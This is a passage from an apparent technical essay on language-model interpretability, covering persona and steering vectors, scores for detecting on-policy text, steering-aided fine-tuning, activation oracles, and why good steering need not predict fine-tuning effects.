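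The drop to 0.489 looks like a real case of the lopsided comparison in the earlier toy example. Among the examples that Min-K%++ ranked highest for Llama, the WildJailbreak dataset supplied 29 of the refusals and 74 of the helpful responses, while the CoCoNot dataset supplied 41 refusals and 5 helpful responses. The vector therefore contains differences between datasets as well as the difference between refusing and helping. Its cosine similarity with the vector from all the data was 0.646, compared with 0.972 for vectors from randomly drawn examples.

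None of these scores can establish who wrote a text. A model may predict a famous speech almost perfectly because it has seen the speech many times, even though a person wrote it. A model also sometimes samples an unlikely word in its own answer, and Gap then falls below zero on text the model wrote. The scores don't reliably detect training data either. For one dataset, Bodin and colleagues compared examples included in the training data with omitted examples whose responses came from the same generator. The scores ranked an included example above an omitted one only 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores mostly measure whether a response resembles what the model would write.

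That resemblance is close to what matters for on-policy text, but this experiment can't settle whether a model should read its own writing. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before any response. The responses only determined which requests to include and whether each counted as a refusal. The near tie by Gap in Tülu therefore doesn't show that self-written text lacks value.

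### The gap between reference answers and a model's own

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, measured how a model's activations differ between its own answers and the answers it is about to train on. (This isn't the group that introduced persona vectors.) In the notation used for projection difference, with $y_i$ for the reference answer and $\tilde y_i$ for the model's own, the gap is

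$$\mathbf{g}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\tilde y_i)\big)$$

Its component along a persona vector is exactly the projection difference.

Chen and colleagues used the gap to change the training. While the model trained on the reference answers, they added $0.5\,\mathbf{g}$ to its activations at a middle layer on every answer token, then removed it after training. In a second version, they rotated each activation slightly towards the gap for its particular prompt. The added vector is meant to supply the style and format of the reference answers, so that the weights can change to improve correctness instead.

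At least one version of the method beat ordinary SFT in 11 of the 12 combinations of three Qwen models and four datasets. On grade-school mathematics, the second version raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 58.8% to 62.8%, averaged over three seeds. Random vectors lowered accuracy by about 4 points in a single run, so the vector's direction matters. The method helped little on code, and it helped little with a Llama model until the researchers changed the layer.

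The largest gains came when the reference answers were long reasoning traces, which these models would rarely write themselves. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 18.1% on a set of competition problems after training on such traces from Qwen3-8B, and the second version raised this to 33.5%. There was almost no gain when the teachers answered without a reasoning trace.

The direction of the gap also depended more on whether the teacher wrote out its reasoning than on which model family the teacher came from. If the gap mainly reflected the fact that someone else had written the text, it should have been similar for all the teachers. So most of it seems to reflect how an answer is written. A developer who uses projection difference can expect this to account for a large part of the raw gap, even if only a little of it lies along any one persona vector.

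### Training a model to describe activations

A model's own text can also help in interpreting its activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Part of its training is predicting the text before or after the point where the activations were recorded. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replaced the web text in this task with reasoning written by the model under study. The oracle's average score over three seeds rose from 0.244 to 0.274, on a scale where 0 is chance.

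There is good reason to expect some gain from using a model's own text. A model's activations on its own reasoning may include a plan for what it writes next, whereas its activations on a web page can only help the oracle guess what someone else wrote. But this argument is about predicting later text, so it may not apply to a persona vector, which averages activations over a finished response.

The gain is also small. Using new training questions while keeping the web text raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues warn that their test doesn't fully isolate the effect of on-policy text, because the new questions also concern the model's own reasoning, so the two changes overlap when combined. Replacing web pages with the model's reasoning also changed the kind of text as well as its author. Using another model's reasoning on the same problems would show whether authorship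 mattered.

### Why good steering need not mean good forecasts

Steering may not reveal an error that would spoil a forecast. In the earlier toy example, the clean vector for frankness was $(2,0)$ and the one contaminated by foreignness was $(2,3)$. If the model's frankness depends only on the first coordinate, adding either vector makes it equally frank. If both are scaled to the same length, the contaminated one needs about 1.8 times the strength to have the same effect, and a researcher who tries many strengths will find the right one.

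Projection difference along the contaminated vector would still mispredict the effect of fine-tuning, because it predicts greater frankness from training on a dataset that differs only in who wrote it.

The three vectors for evil in Olmo raise the same problem for forecasts based on cosines. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and the vector for some other trait has a cosine of 0.5 with one of them, its cosine with the other could be anything from −0.5 to 1. When the two forecasts differ, at most one can be right, and steering gives little help in choosing between them because the evil vectors steer about equally well.

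A vector can also steer a model poorly and still contain information about training. Chen and colleagues took the gap between the reference answers and the model's own and added it to models trained without it, but the answers became no more accurate. Ordinary SFT nevertheless moved the activations partly in the direction of the gap. When the researchers supplied the gap during training, the activations moved almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about −0.05. The gap therefore gave some indication of how training would move the activations, though a general test of forecasting would need many datasets and a measure of behaviour.

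Being able to interpret activations doesn't guarantee that they predict the effects of fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues point out that a trait may be easy to detect in an activation that has little influence on what the model does next. Steering tests that influence, but it doesn't show which changes a dataset's gradients will favour. In the earlier experiments on animal preferences, steering the starting model did predict which preferences the students would acquire, but the researchers already knew which direction training would favour.

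Olmo's public checkpoints could be used to compare steering and forecasting directly. Liu and colleagues measured the side effects of SFT on the final pre-trained Olmo-3-7B. A researcher could run one fixed set of elicitation text for the 66 values through earlier checkpoints, compute the cosines at each, and compare them with those side effects. The researcher could also try to steer the final model with the same vectors. If some checkpoints give accurate forecasts but their vectors fail to steer the final model, then a model other than the starting model can be useful for forecasting without being useful for steering.
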